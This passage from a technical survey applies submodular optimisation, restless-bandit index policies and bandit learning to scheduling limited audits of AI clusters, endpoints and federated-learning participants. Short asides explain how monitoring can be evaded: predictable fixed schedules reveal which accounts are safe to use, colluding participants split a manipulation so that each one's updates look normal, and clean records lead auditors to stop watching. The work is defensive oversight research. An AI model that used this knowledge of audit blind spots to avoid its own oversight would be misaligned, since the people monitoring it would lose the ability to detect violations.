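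Expected coverage is submodular even when audits may fail to find what they reach. For any given pattern of failures, a plan's value is the ordinary coverage of the audits that succeed. The expected value is an average over these patterns, and an average of submodular functions is submodular. This holds even if failures are correlated, for example because two audits rely on the same broken logging tool, provided that the auditor accounts for the correlation when calculating expected gains. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* therefore treats expected coverage as a standard submodular objective, but notes that choosing audits one at a time based on earlier results requires further conditions.

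If a violation counts only when two auditors find it independently, all the value comes from adding the second auditor. *Toward Optimal Sniffer-Channel Assignment for Reliable Monitoring in Multi-Channel Wireless Networks* (Shin, Bagchi and Wang, 2013) describes this problem for radio monitors that make mistakes, where several had to watch the same device. The objective was not submodular, so the earlier guarantees did not carry over.

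### Choosing the next audit after seeing the last result

An auditor rarely has to fix the whole plan in advance. If an audit finds a violation, the auditor can use the days reserved for that channel to audit others. A plan that adapts in this way is a decision tree that specifies the next audit for each possible series of results, and there are far more such trees than sets of audits.

Golovin and Krause found a condition under which the greedy rule still works. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from audit e, given the results ψ seen so far. The objective is *adaptive submodular* if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ. In other words, further results never increase the expected gain from a remaining audit. If the expected gains are also never negative, an auditor who always picks the largest Δ gets at least 63% of the expected value of the best decision tree with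 the same number of audits. This guarantee requires the auditor's starting probabilities to be correct, and Golovin and Krause largely leave open the problem of finding rules that tolerate incorrect ones.

Their first example is a set of sensors, any of which may turn out to be broken once installed. The condition holds because learning that one sensor has failed doesn't make another cover more ground than it would have on its own. It also holds for audits of channels whose violations are unrelated, because a result in one channel changes nothing in the others, and a clean day in a channel makes a violation there seem less likely.

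Investigations often violate adaptive submodularity. Suppose someone has misused a stolen access key at one of 100 endpoints, and a central log records which one. Reading the log has no immediate gain because it catches nobody, while auditing a random endpoint has a 1% chance of catching the misuse. An auditor with two days who follows the greedy rule therefore audits two endpoints and succeeds 2% of the time. Reading the log first and then auditing the endpoint it lists would succeed every time. The log entry raises the value of that endpoint's audit from 0.01 to 1, and adaptive submodularity rules out such increases. Golovin and Krause prove that no fast method has a useful guarantee once the condition fails, since its result can be worse than the best possible by a factor nearly as large as the number of items to choose from. An auditor who expects clues of this kind should plan at least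 two steps ahead, or treat reading the log and following it up as a single audit.

*Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) reviews a known result that, for a fixed budget, the best plan made in advance is worth at least 63% of the best adaptive plan, which uses results as they arrive. The loss from planning in advance is much larger when the task is to reach everything with the least effort. An advance plan may then take more effort than an adaptive one by a factor proportional to Q, the total amount to be reached. The paper shows that planning in r rounds, with results read only between rounds, reduces this factor to roughly Q^(1/r). With 10,000 accounts to reach, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor falls from 10,000 with one round to 100 with two and about 22 with three. An auditor with twenty days and no duty to reach every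 account can therefore safely plan most of those days at once, but one who must reach every account should stop at least once to look at the results.

All of this assumes that each audit's result is independent of the others. In the stolen key example, the results depend on each other, so a plan fixed in advance would be close to useless.

### When estimated gains are too noisy

The proof of the 63% guarantee assumes that each pick has the largest gain, but an auditor can only estimate the gains. Haghtalab and colleagues had the same difficulty in choosing k machines to monitor so as to maximise the chance of detecting malware before it spreads through a network to a target. That chance is too hard to compute exactly, so they estimated it by simulating the spread many times. They proved that the greedy rule, applied to these estimates, gives a detection probability of at least (1 − 1/e) ×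 OPT − ε, where the defender can make the error ε as small as they like. The results were essentially optimal on random networks and on a map of the internet's main networks. The guarantee covers malware that starts from a machine chosen at random. The problem is far harder if an attacker can choose the route after seeing the monitors.

The accuracy comes from running many simulations. The formula requires (8k²/ε²) × ln(2kN/δ) of them for each estimate, where k is the number of monitors, N is the number of candidate machines and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For ten monitors among 200 machines, with ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 3.6 million runs. Simulations are easy to run in such numbers, but an auditor estimating how often a cluster breaks the rules may have only a dozen past audits to go on.

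The proof also shows how much error is too much. Suppose each estimated gain can be wrong by up to η in either direction. The chosen audit may then be worth 2η less than the best one available, and the guarantee drops to

[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × (OPT − 2kη).

The guarantee disappears once the error η reaches OPT/(2k), half the average value of an audit in the best plan. For example, if the best ten audits reach 100 accounts with no overlap, they average ten accounts each. If estimates can be off by up to five accounts, the auditor could estimate both a worthless audit and a ten-account audit at five, and the rule could pick ten worthless ones.

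Proportional errors do less damage. If every estimate is within 20% of the truth, each pick is worth at least two thirds of the best available (0.8 ÷ 1.2), and the same argument guarantees 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%, of the optimum. If estimates may be off by a factor of two either way, the guarantee falls to 22%, and for a factor of five it falls to 4%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every error favors the wrong choice. With channels A to D, one estimate wrong by a factor of five caused a loss of at most 11%. An error shared by all the estimates, such as doubling every gain, does no harm because the ranking stays the same. The dangerous error is estimating zero for a channel that contains violations, because the greedy rule may then never audit it.

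### Wireless sniffers

The closest precedent with measurements comes from wireless networks. A *sniffer* is a cheap radio receiver that records nearby traffic so that an administrator can find faults or intruders. Each sniffer can listen to only one channel (frequency band) at a time, and there are too few sniffers to cover every channel everywhere. Wireless users correspond to the accounts an auditor wants to reach, and tuning a sniffer to a channel corresponds to sending an auditor to a particular record. In 2009, Shin and Bagchi treated the choice of monitoring points and channels in a mesh network as a maximum coverage problem with caps. In 2010, Chhetri, Nguyen and colleagues studied a version in which the sniffers are already in place and only their channels must be chosen. Nguyen and colleagues later extended that version.

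In Nguyen and colleagues' main model, the administrator knows which users each sniffer can detect and the probability pᵤ that user u is transmitting at a given moment. The administrator tunes each sniffer to one radio channel to maximize the sum of pᵤ over all the users covered, which is the expected number of active users detected. For example, if two users on different channels are active 20% and 50% of the time, and each is within range of a different sniffer, the best tuning detects 0.7 active users on average. They show that some fixed tuning is always at least as good as switching channels at random, because the users do not react to the sniffers.

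The problem is NP-hard even with two radio channels and equally active users, and no fast method can guarantee more than 87.5% of the best value unless P = NP. The greedy rule guarantees 50%, and rounding a fractional plan guarantees 63%. These results leave open whether a fast method could guarantee between 63% and 87.5%.

In a second model, the administrator learns only whether each sniffer's channel is busy or silent. When two sniffers both report activity, they may have heard two different users or the same one. An inspector who can read a site's power use but not its job logs is in a similar position. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the administrator knows which users are in range of each sniffer, these reports are enough to work out how active each user is, as long as no two users are in range of exactly the same sniffers. Users who are can be counted as one without affecting the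 tuning. When the ranges are also unknown, statistical methods can estimate them from which sniffers tend to report activity at the same time.

The tests used both simulated and real traffic. The simulation placed 500 users at random in a 500-metre square, with 25 sniffers in a grid and between three and nine radio channels. The baseline tuned each sniffer to its own busiest channel, as an administrator would without coordination. Both the greedy rule and the rounding method beat this baseline and came close to a theoretical upper limit for any tuning. The number of users heard fell as channels were added, because the same 25 sniffers had more channels to cover.

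Up to 21 sniffers in one building at the University of Houston recorded the real traffic, which covered 655 users on three channels over six hours. With the greedy rule or the rounding method, the sniffers detected about 50% more active users than with uncoordinated tuning. The gains flattened as the number of sniffers rose because the sniffers already detected most users. The busy-or-silent model did worse on this traffic than on simulated traffic. Most real users were active less than 1% of the time, and the estimation method discarded many of them as noise.

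The 50% gain is the most useful figure here for an auditor because it compares teams that plan together with teams that each go to the busiest place they can see. Audit teams working for different sponsors could easily do the latter. But the figure comes from one building where more than half of the users shared a single radio channel, so it is not a reliable estimate of the gain for AI audits. Nobody in this line of work has tried the methods on AI clusters or endpoints.

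The analogy with AI channels is weakest in what the auditor has to know beforehand. The administrator can measure every pᵤ by tuning all the sniffers to each channel in turn for a while, because radio activity is frequent and detectable by anyone in range. Violations are rare and an audit can miss them, so a quick sweep won't show how common they are in each AI channel. Zheng, Le and Han, in *Approximate online learning algorithms for optimal monitoring in multi-channel wireless networks*, drop the assumption that user activity is known in advance, which makes tuning a learning problem, but the learning still relies on activity that the sniffers can detect.

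Retuning a sniffer is also quick, while an audit team may need weeks of clearance before it can move to another site. More seriously, the estimation method ignores anyone active less than 1% of the time. That does little harm when the aim is to count active users, but an auditor looking for a single dangerous agent run might miss the account that matters. A fixed tuning is harmless when nobody is hiding, but a customer who discovers it can work out which accounts are safe to use.

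### Audits in federated learning

One application of these ideas that directly concerns AI is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates. Since the server never sees the data, a participant can send updates that improve its score, and therefore its reward, without improving the model.

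*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple rule for dividing an audit budget among participants, aimed at those with the most room to game the scoring system. It measures that room by how much the system lets a participant raise its score for each unit of real harm to the model's usefulness. The paper claims a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for the audit rule. This is the greedy guarantee for a submodular objective, so it holds only if each additional audit brings diminishing returns. The experiments use a simplified simulator and a federated version of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small clothing images. These settings differ from a commercial API, and even more from a cluster that runs agents for days.

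Diminishing returns are plausible when participants cheat separately, but less so when they collude, which Kim and colleagues also study. Two participants could split a manipulation so that each one's updates look normal and the manipulation shows only when both are examined together. Auditing either one alone would find nothing, so the greedy rule would not select either one first. An auditor who suspects a particular pair can list both as a single audit at their combined cost. With 100 participants, though, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so most auditors would need some evidence of collusion before auditing any pair together.

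## Moving auditors as activity changes

An auditor planning for a single period can ignore changes in activity, but one planning over several weeks needs a way to discount findings as they age and a rule for choosing which channel to audit next. We assume for now that the auditor knows how quickly each channel changes.

### How findings age

In the simplest model, a channel in any given week is either *quiet*, with no violation, or *active*, with one. Let p01 be the probability that a quiet channel is active the following week, and p11 the probability that an active channel is still active. If the auditor's belief that the channel is active is b, and nobody audits it, next week's belief is

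b′ = b·p11 + (1 − b)·p01.

The first term covers a violation that continues and the second covers a new one.

The table shows how beliefs about two invented channels change after a single perfect audit with no further checks. The fast channel has p01 = 0.30 and p11 = 0.60, and causes 1 unit of harm per active week. The slow channel has p01 = 0.02 and p11 = 0.95, and causes 20 units per active week.

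| Weeks since the audit | Fast, found quiet | Fast, found active | Slow, found quiet | Slow, found active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.039 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.072 | 0.820 |

After four weeks, the belief about the fast channel is about 0.43 whatever the audit found. For the slow channel it is still either 0.07 or 0.82, depending on the result. This is because each week the formula multiplies the gap between any two beliefs by p11 − p01. That factor is 0.30 for the fast channel, so half of the information is gone in about four days. For the slow channel it is 0.93, and losing half takes nearly ten weeks, so a violation found there in early March is still useful evidence in May.

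### Looking one week ahead

Suppose the auditor has one perfect audit a week and found both channels quiet last week. Suppose also that an audit catches that week's harm but doesn't affect whether the channel is active the next week, perhaps because a banned customer simply opens another account. The obvious rule is to audit the channel with the larger belief times harm. If every audit finds nothing, the first four weeks go like this:

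| Week | Fast: belief × harm | Slow: belief × harm | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Slow |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Slow |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.40 | Fast |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Slow |

As long as audits come back clean, the auditor keeps alternating two weeks on the slow channel with one on the fast channel. If an audit finds the slow channel active, the value of auditing it the next week rises to 0.95 × 20 = 19, and the auditor should stay there until an audit comes back clean.

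This one-step rule leaves out the effect of today's audit on later decisions. Finding the slow channel active is worth far more than the 20 units caught that week, because the auditor then knows to audit it again.

### Putting a price on an audit

The full problem is a restless bandit, where unattended processes keep changing too. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes a decision maker who can attend to M of N processes at a time, where each process yields a reward that depends on its state and on whether it gets attention. In the classic bandit problem, unattended processes don't change, and a simple rule is optimal. When they can all change, the best choice for one channel depends on the beliefs about all the others. With 40 channels and ten possible beliefs for each, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer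 scientists consider stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed a way round this by letting the auditor exceed M in some weeks as long as the average over time was M. The auditor can then replace the weekly limit with a price λ for each audit and decide about each channel separately. The *Whittle index* of a channel is the price at which auditing it now and leaving it for now are equally good. Niño-Mora's review presents λ as a subsidy for leaving a channel alone, while *Conditions for Indexability of Restless Bandits* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) presents it as a charge for auditing one, but both versions lead to the same index.

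For the two-state channel with perfect audits, the index follows from comparing waiting times. Suppose the auditor waits k weeks after a clean audit before auditing again and, on finding activity, returns every week until the next clean result. Let bₖ be the belief after k weeks. The audit finds activity with probability bₖ, and a spell of activity then produces 1/(1 − p11) findings on average. The expected number of findings per cycle is therefore

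Nₖ = bₖ / (1 − p11).

The cycle lasts k + Nₖ weeks on average and uses Nₖ + 1 audits, including the clean one at the end. With harm h per active week, the net gain per week is

[h·Nₖ − λ(Nₖ + 1)] / (k + Nₖ).

The index after k weeks is the price at which waiting k weeks and waiting k + 1 weeks give the same gain. Solving for it gives

λₖ = h × [(k + 1)Nₖ − k·Nₖ₊₁] / [1 + k·Nₖ − (k − 1)Nₖ₊₁].

For the slow channel, N₂ is 0.772 and N₃ is 1.118, so the index two weeks after a clean audit is 20 × 0.080 / 1.426, or 1.12.

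| Weeks since a clean audit | Fast: belief × harm | Fast: index | Slow: belief × harm | Slow: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 2.07 |

From the second week on, the index is higher than the harm the auditor expects to catch that week, and the difference is the value of knowing where to audit afterwards.

The index policy then has four steps:

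1. Calculate the index of every channel for every belief it can reach. This can be done in advance.
2. Each week, update the beliefs, using the audit results where there are any and the formula for b′ elsewhere.
3. Look up each channel's current index.
4. Audit the M channels with the highest indices, and return to step 2.

In the example, this policy audits the slow channel in week 1 (0.40 against 0.30), the fast one in week 2 (0.44 against 0.40), the slow one in week 3 (1.12 against 0.30) and the fast one in week 4. It alternates between the two channels, whereas the one-step rule would have spent two weeks out of three on the slow one.

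### Does the index beat the one-step rule?

On these two channels, the answer depends on whether violations continue after an audit finds them. In the middle column below, they do, as assumed earlier. In the last column, an audit ends any violation immediately, before it does that week's harm, with the index recalculated to match.

| Rule | Harm caught per week, if violations continue | Harm missed per week, if audits end them |
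|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 5.727 | 0.363 |
| Index policy | 5.725 | 0.350 |
| Strict alternation | 3.07 | 0.350 |
| Slow channel only | 5.71 | 0.43 |

If violations continue, the index policy does very slightly worse than the one-step rule, which is possible because the index is not guaranteed to be optimal for two channels. Replacing the weekly limit with a price on audits gives an upper bound of about 5.76 units a week on what any rule could catch, so both rules are within 1% of the best possible. Strict alternation does much worse because it moves the auditor off the slow channel in the middle of a violation.

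If audits end violations, the index policy misses about 4% less harm than the one-step rule. The index policy alternates between the two channels, missing 0.40 in the week the slow channel is unwatched and 0.30 in the week the fast channel is unwatched. That is 0.70 every two weeks, or 0.35 a week. The one-step rule misses 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.39 = 1.09 every three weeks, or about 0.36 a week. The index policy is a fixed rotation here because every channel is quiet after its audit, whatever the auditor found, so the results don't affect which channel to audit next.

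An auditor should therefore first learn what happens after a violation is found. If the company fixes the problem promptly and it stays fixed, a good schedule set in advance may be enough. If violations persist or return, auditors have to adjust the schedule based on what they find.

The index's advantage is clearer in larger tests. In a detailed numerical study, Akbarzadeh and Mahajan found that the Whittle index generally came close to the optimal policy and did considerably better than the one-step rule. Their models are abstract and intended for applications such as machine maintenance, so applying the result to AI channels relies on analogy.

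### When the index exists and when it works

The index makes sense only if a channel is *indexable*, meaning that as the price of an audit rises, the set of beliefs at which it is best to leave the channel alone only grows. If it were best to leave a channel alone at a price of 1 but audit it at a price of 2, no single number could represent its priority. Liu, Jia and Zhang (2023), in *PCL-Indexability and Whittle Index for Restless Bandits with General Observation Models*, caution that some restless bandits are not indexable and that indexability can be hard to prove.

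Akbarzadeh and Mahajan prove that some groups of models always pass. In one group, attention resets a process to a known condition, as when an audit ends a violation. Another group consists of all models with a discount factor below 0.5, meaning that harm next period counts less than half as much as harm now. Few people would accept such a steep discount for weekly audits.

Whittle also conjectured that his policy becomes nearly optimal as the number of channels grows, provided that the channels fall into a fixed set of types in fixed proportions and the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of channels. Dance and Silander (2017) report in *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* that Weber and Weiss found counterexamples in 1990 in which the channels were indexable but the conjecture failed. Weber and Weiss also found conditions under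 which it holds, which Verloop later extended to populations whose members differ and come and go. These results cover processes with finitely many states, while a belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

The proven guarantees are weaker for a fixed number of channels. Niño-Mora's review describes an algorithm by Guha and colleagues, based on a closely related index, that is guaranteed to achieve just under half of the best possible average reward. The guarantee covers a class of problems that includes two-state channels like these.

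A channel's index doesn't depend on the other channels, so when a customer opens an account or an operator closes a cluster, the auditor only has to add or delete one row.

That convenience depends on channels changing independently. A software release may cause the same fault in thirty clusters on the same day, and a customer banned from one endpoint may turn up at another. In both cases a finding in one channel should raise the priority of others, but the index cannot do that. The auditor would have to update the related beliefs by hand or treat the group as one channel.

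### Audits that miss violations

So far, one clean audit has proved that a channel is quiet. If an audit finds a violation only with probability d, Bayes' rule lowers the belief after a clean result to

(1 − d)b / (1 − d·b),

and the weekly formula for b′ then applies as before. Suppose an auditor found the slow channel active last week, and each audit has a detection probability of 0.5. After one, two, three and four clean audits in a row, the belief for the following week is 0.86, 0.72, 0.55 and 0.37. Even after three clean audits, the violation is more likely than not to be still there. With perfect audits, one clean result would have lowered the belief to 0.02.

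*Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) studies this model, in which a positive result is certain and a negative one is ambiguous. Its main application is a radio device looking for a free frequency. The device succeeds only when the frequency is free, but may fail even then. In auditing, the free frequency corresponds to a violation that the auditor is looking for.

Earlier proofs of indexability for this model needed conditions that an auditor would rarely meet. The proof by Wang and colleagues holds only if the chance of a miss is at most p01(1 − p11) / [(1 − p01)p11]. This limit is 29% for the fast channel and 0.1% for the slow one, so the proof covers the slow channel only if audits there are almost perfect. Other proofs require harm next period to count less than a third as much as harm now, or allow only weak persistence from one period to the next.

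Niño-Mora proves that the conditions for indexability hold for part of the range of thresholds, where a threshold is the belief above which a channel gets attention. For the rest of the range he has only numerical evidence, from a search over a wide grid of parameters that found no violations. In simulations, his index policy usually beat the standard alternatives, often by a large margin.

However, the policy sometimes fell well short of the theoretical ceiling, which could mean that the policy is poor or that the ceiling is too high to reach. In tests with two types of channel, he also saw no evidence that the policy approaches the optimum as the system grows. An auditor with hundreds of clusters and endpoints therefore can't rely on scale alone to make the index nearly optimal when audits miss things.

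The belief must also be corrected for false alarms, which Liu and colleagues allow for along with more than two states. If the slow channel has a belief of 2%, a detection probability of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a positive result raises the belief only to 17%, because most alarms come from quiet channels. Each series of results leads to a different belief, so the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. Liu and colleagues found numerically that the beliefs settle close to a limited set of values, which let them calculate an approximate index that performed well in their simulations.

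### When a channel looks safe

An auditor with a fixed number of audits each week decides only where to use them, but one who pays for each audit can also choose to stop. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) examines when stopping is a mistake. Its motivating case is New York City's inspections for illegally subdivided housing. Inspectors following up complaints found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate in 13% of cases. Once analysts used city data to predict violations, the figure rose above 70%. The higher rate covers only the buildings that inspectors visited, not those that the predictions ranked as safe.

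In the model, a hidden state switches between low risk and high risk. The switching rates are ρL from low to high and ρH from high to low. Violations occur only in the high-risk state, at a rate v, and the auditor chooses a monitoring intensity y between 0 and 1. A detected violation proves that the state is high-risk. While no detection occurs, the belief p changes at the rate

ρL(1 − p) − ρH·p − v·y·p(1 − p).

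The first two terms come from the state switching on its own. The third comes from auditing and finding nothing. It vanishes if y is zero, because an absence of findings is evidence of safety only when someone is auditing.

This example uses weekly rates of ρL = 0.02 and ρH = 0.05, similar to the slow channel, and v = 0.5. Without monitoring, the belief drifts to 29%. With full monitoring and no findings, it settles at 3.6% rather than zero because the state can switch back at any time. Monitoring 29% of the time holds the belief at 10%.

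Che and colleagues compare an auditor who ignores past results with one who uses them but considers only immediate payoffs. In the long run, the second does no better. For example, suppose a missed violation causes a loss of 1 and full monitoring costs 0.05 a week. The auditor who ignores results always monitors because the average risk justifies it, and so spends 0.05 a week. The short-sighted auditor monitors fully while the belief is above 10%, the level at which the expected weekly loss from not monitoring is also 0.05. At 10%, this auditor monitors only 29% of the time, spending 0.0145 a week on monitoring and losing 0.0355 to missed violations, which again totals 0.05.

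The optimal policy does better by continuing to monitor at beliefs where the immediate catch alone wouldn't justify monitoring, because a detection would show that the risk has returned. When the belief reaches a lower cutoff, the policy settles into partial monitoring instead of stopping. Che and colleagues prove this for a simple model but don't test it on data. Still, a company that switches off monitoring for customers with clean records would be making the short-sighted auditor's mistake.

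### Planning a rotation in advance

An audit team may have to fix its calendar months ahead, or promise not to visit any site more than once a quarter. It then needs to divide the audits into weekly groups so that each group gives a good view of all the sites.

The usual approach of choosing the best set of records first and then dividing them among the weeks can leave some weeks with much less coverage than necessary. Suppose an auditor can read two records a week for two weeks, and each record only once. Records A and A′ each show accounts 1 to 6, B and B′ each show accounts 7 to 12, C shows only account 13, and D shows only account 14. The best set of four is A, B, C and D, which together show all 14 accounts. But however the auditor divides them, at least one week covers no more than seven accounts. Reading A and B in the first week and A′ and B′ in the second covers 12 accounts each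 week. Overlapping records waste capacity when read in the same week, but they let the auditor cover the same accounts in different weeks.

Krause, Rajagopal and colleagues (2008), in *Simultaneous Placement and Scheduling of Sensors*, developed a method for making both choices together. Their problem was battery life: sensors last longer if they take turns. The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best possible average over the slots, as it does for other plans with caps, but it can leave individual slots almost empty. Their method, eSPASS, aims to make the worst slot as good as possible:

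1. Guess a target value c for every slot.
2. Give a slot of its own to any sensor that reaches c/6 alone.
3. Spread the other sensors over the remaining slots with the greedy rule, giving no credit for value above c.
4. Move sensors from well-supplied slots to those still below c/6.
5. Raise the guess if every slot reaches c/6, lower it if the greedy total shows that c was out of reach, and repeat.

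The worst slot in the resulting schedule has at least one sixth of the best achievable value, apart from a small error that the user can set. This guarantee is weak, but a bound calculated for the particular data can be much tighter. On traffic data from a Californian highway, this bound showed that the schedules were at least 78% as good as the best possible with two groups and 70% with five.

With 50 sensors on that highway, choosing the locations and schedule together maintained a given accuracy over eight time slots, compared with six when the locations were chosen first. In a simulated contamination of a city water network with 12,527 junctions, eSPASS needed 18 sensors in three rotating groups to protect 85% of the population that full coverage would have protected, while the two-stage method needed twice as many. Schedules that eSPASS built for the worst slot were also close to the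 best on average, but those built for the average performed far worse in their worst slot.

In the test most similar to auditing, cars served as traffic sensors, and the system limited how often it queried each driver. Querying each car at most once a week reduced accuracy in the worst period by only 23% compared with daily queries, while a limit of once a month roughly halved accuracy. This suggests that auditors could accept firm caps on visits to each site without losing much accuracy, provided that many sites resemble one another, as many cars on the same roads do. Nobody has measured how far that holds for AI clusters.

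This kind of rotation stays the same whatever the audits find. It also assumes that a group of audits has the same value every week. One sensible arrangement would use part of the capacity for a planned rotation and direct the rest by the index.

In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) fix the positions of a few sensors, then repeatedly choose the direction each one faces at random so that an intruder can't predict it. Their method adds sensors one at a time, judging each placement by how well it performs with the best random schedule. An AI auditor similarly can't quickly change the sites where its staff have clearance, but can choose different records for them to read each week.

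In simulations on a 19-by-19 grid with up to five sensors, this greedy placement averaged 92% of the optimal score and found the optimum in over half of the cases. The score is the negative logarithm of the chance of missing the intruder, so if the optimum had a 10% chance of a miss, a placement with 92% of its score would have a 12% chance, about a fifth higher. Optimising positions and directions together also beat randomising either or both.

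The method is guaranteed to score at least half the optimum, minus a penalty for gains that don't diminish. Bhargav and colleagues call their upper limit on that penalty conservative, but with two or more sensors it is so large that the guaranteed score is negative. The guarantee is useful only with a much smaller penalty estimated for the specific case, and the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

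### The cost of moving

None of these schedules accounts for the cost of moving auditors. Dance and Silander became interested in the problem because of parking surveys, in which a city moves a few portable cameras between streets every day or week and relies on payment data elsewhere. AI companies similarly have cheap automated monitoring and scarce human audits. But their model includes a cost for each observation and none for moving a camera, whereas an audit team that changes sites may need new clearances, new software access and several days to learn how the new site works.

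In the two-channel example, even a small penalty for moving can change the plan. This again assumes that audits end violations, and the penalty is measured in the same units as harm. Alternating is best while the penalty is below about 0.04 units per move. Above that, the auditor should spend two weeks on the slow channel for each week on the fast one, then progressively longer as the penalty rises. At about 0.11 units, the auditor should stop visiting the fast channel. This threshold is about a quarter of the 0.40 units of harm expected from the slow channel in the week after an audit.

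A moving cost also undermines the index, because the value of auditing a channel then depends on where the auditor is. A simple remedy is to move an auditor only when another channel's index exceeds the current channel's by some margin, and to test a few margins by simulation. Another is to give each team a group of sites where it already has access and let it move freely within the group.

### Signs that the rates have changed

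Every belief in this model depends on p01 and p11, which can also change. Suppose violations in the slow channel used to last 20 weeks on average and now last two, so p11 has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5. Four weeks after finding a violation, an auditor using the old figure would estimate an 82% chance that it is still there, when the true chance would be 9%.

Audit results can reveal such a change if the auditor records the belief before each audit and compares it with the outcome. For thirty audits of the slow channel, each one week after a clean result, the model predicts 0.6 findings in total and about a 2% chance of three or more. The length of violations provides another check. Only 14% of violations in the slow channel should end within three weeks, so the chance of two in a row being that short is also about 2%. Neither result would prove that the rates have changed, and an auditor watching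 a hundred channels should expect a few such coincidences.

Findings in the slow channel should become more common the longer it goes unaudited, from 2% after one week to 10% after six. If they are equally common after short and long gaps between audits, the two-state model is probably wrong for that channel.

Some changes are visible without an audit, such as a new tenant on a cluster or a new model version on an endpoint. The old findings then describe a different system, so the auditor should raise the belief to at least the channel's long-run average (29% for the slow channel) and reconsider both rates.

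An estimate of zero is as dangerous here as in a single-period plan. Suppose the auditor sets p01 to zero because a channel has always been clean. Once an error-free audit finds the channel clean again, the auditor's belief that it is not clean stays at zero, and neither the one-step rule nor the index gives a reason to audit it again and correct the estimate.

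## Learning violation rates while auditing

Estimates above zero can also go uncorrected, because auditors find violations only in the channels they audit. The findings are *censored*, so the log looks the same whether an unaudited channel is clean or full of violations. For example, if ten audits of endpoint A found three violations and endpoint B was never audited, the log contains three violations at A and none at B, but this is no evidence that B is cleaner.

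The scheduling methods so far took the rates as known. Here the auditor has to estimate them from the same audits that catch violations.

### How an early accident becomes a pattern

Suppose audits find a violation 10% of the time at each of two endpoints, A and B. The auditor starts with one past finding at each and picks an endpoint with probability proportional to its past findings. The next finding is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, the auditor then audits A two thirds of the time, and the following finding comes from A with probability 2/3. If that finding also comes from A, the probability rises to 3/4.

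After ten new findings, or roughly 100 audits, all eleven possible splits between the endpoints are equally likely, so there is a 36% chance (4/11) that one endpoint has produced at least nine of the ten. If the auditor had tossed a coin to choose the endpoint for each audit, the chance would be 2%.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process for software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Drawing a ball sends an officer to that area, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. When the areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of visits is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With three past findings at A and one at B, A's expected share is 75% however long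 the auditor continues, and there is a 27% chance that its long-run share exceeds 90%.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ, even at 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits. But this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, the number of findings in the 11% area grows as the 1.1th power of the number in the 10% area. If each area starts with one finding, the 10% area would need over three billion findings before the 11% area got 90% of the visits. An AI auditor is much more likely to be misled by a few early findings than by a small difference in rates.

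Their simulations used two areas of Oakland, which had 609 and 379 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Allocating visits in proportion to those daily rates would have sent officers to the first area 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved towards sending them there every time, even though each record had a 1% chance of expiring after every round. Discarding old data therefore doesn't necessarily stop the feedback loop. It can even make the problem worse, because an endpoint whose last finding expires will never get another visit under this rule.

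Reports that arrive without an audit, such as customer complaints, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the violation rates are 30% and 10%, so that the first endpoint has 75% of the violations. If reports reflect the true rates and the auditor weights them equally with audit findings, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that endpoint 82% of the audits in the long run, compared with 100% without reports. But many AI violations have no victim who would complain. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for unequal sampling by giving less weight to findings from heavily visited areas, which brought their simulated urns back to the true proportions. This requires some visits everywhere, because an area with no visits has no findings to weight.

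An auditor who always goes to the channel with the highest average violation rate so far can get stuck much sooner. Suppose A's true rate is 10% and B's is 20%, and the auditor audits each once. There is an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) of a finding at A and none at B. The auditor will then never return to B, even though A is the cleaner of the two, because A's average will always be above zero and B's will remain at zero.

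### Rules that allow for uncertainty

Researchers usually judge a learning rule by its *regret*, the total shortfall in findings compared with a benchmark that uses the true rates. In the table, T is the number of rounds, n the number of channels, k the number of audits per round and c the number of times the rates change. The bounds show how fast regret can grow, ignoring constants.

| Situation | Rule | Benchmark | Regret grows at most as |
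|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rates | Upper confidence | The channel with the highest rate | log T |
| Rates change c times | Upper confidence, sliding window | The best channel at each moment | √(cT log T) |
| Rates change c times | Upper confidence, discounted | The best channel at each moment | √(cT) × log T |
| Rates change in any way | EXP3 | The best single channel in hindsight | √(Tn ln n) |
| Channels overlap | k copies of EXP3 | 63% of the best fixed set of k audits | k√(Tn ln n) |

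For stable rates, the best-known rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. It gives each channel credit for being poorly known:

1. Audit every channel once.
2. Score each channel as findings/m + √(2 ln t / m), where m is the number of audits it has had and t is the number of audits so far in all channels.
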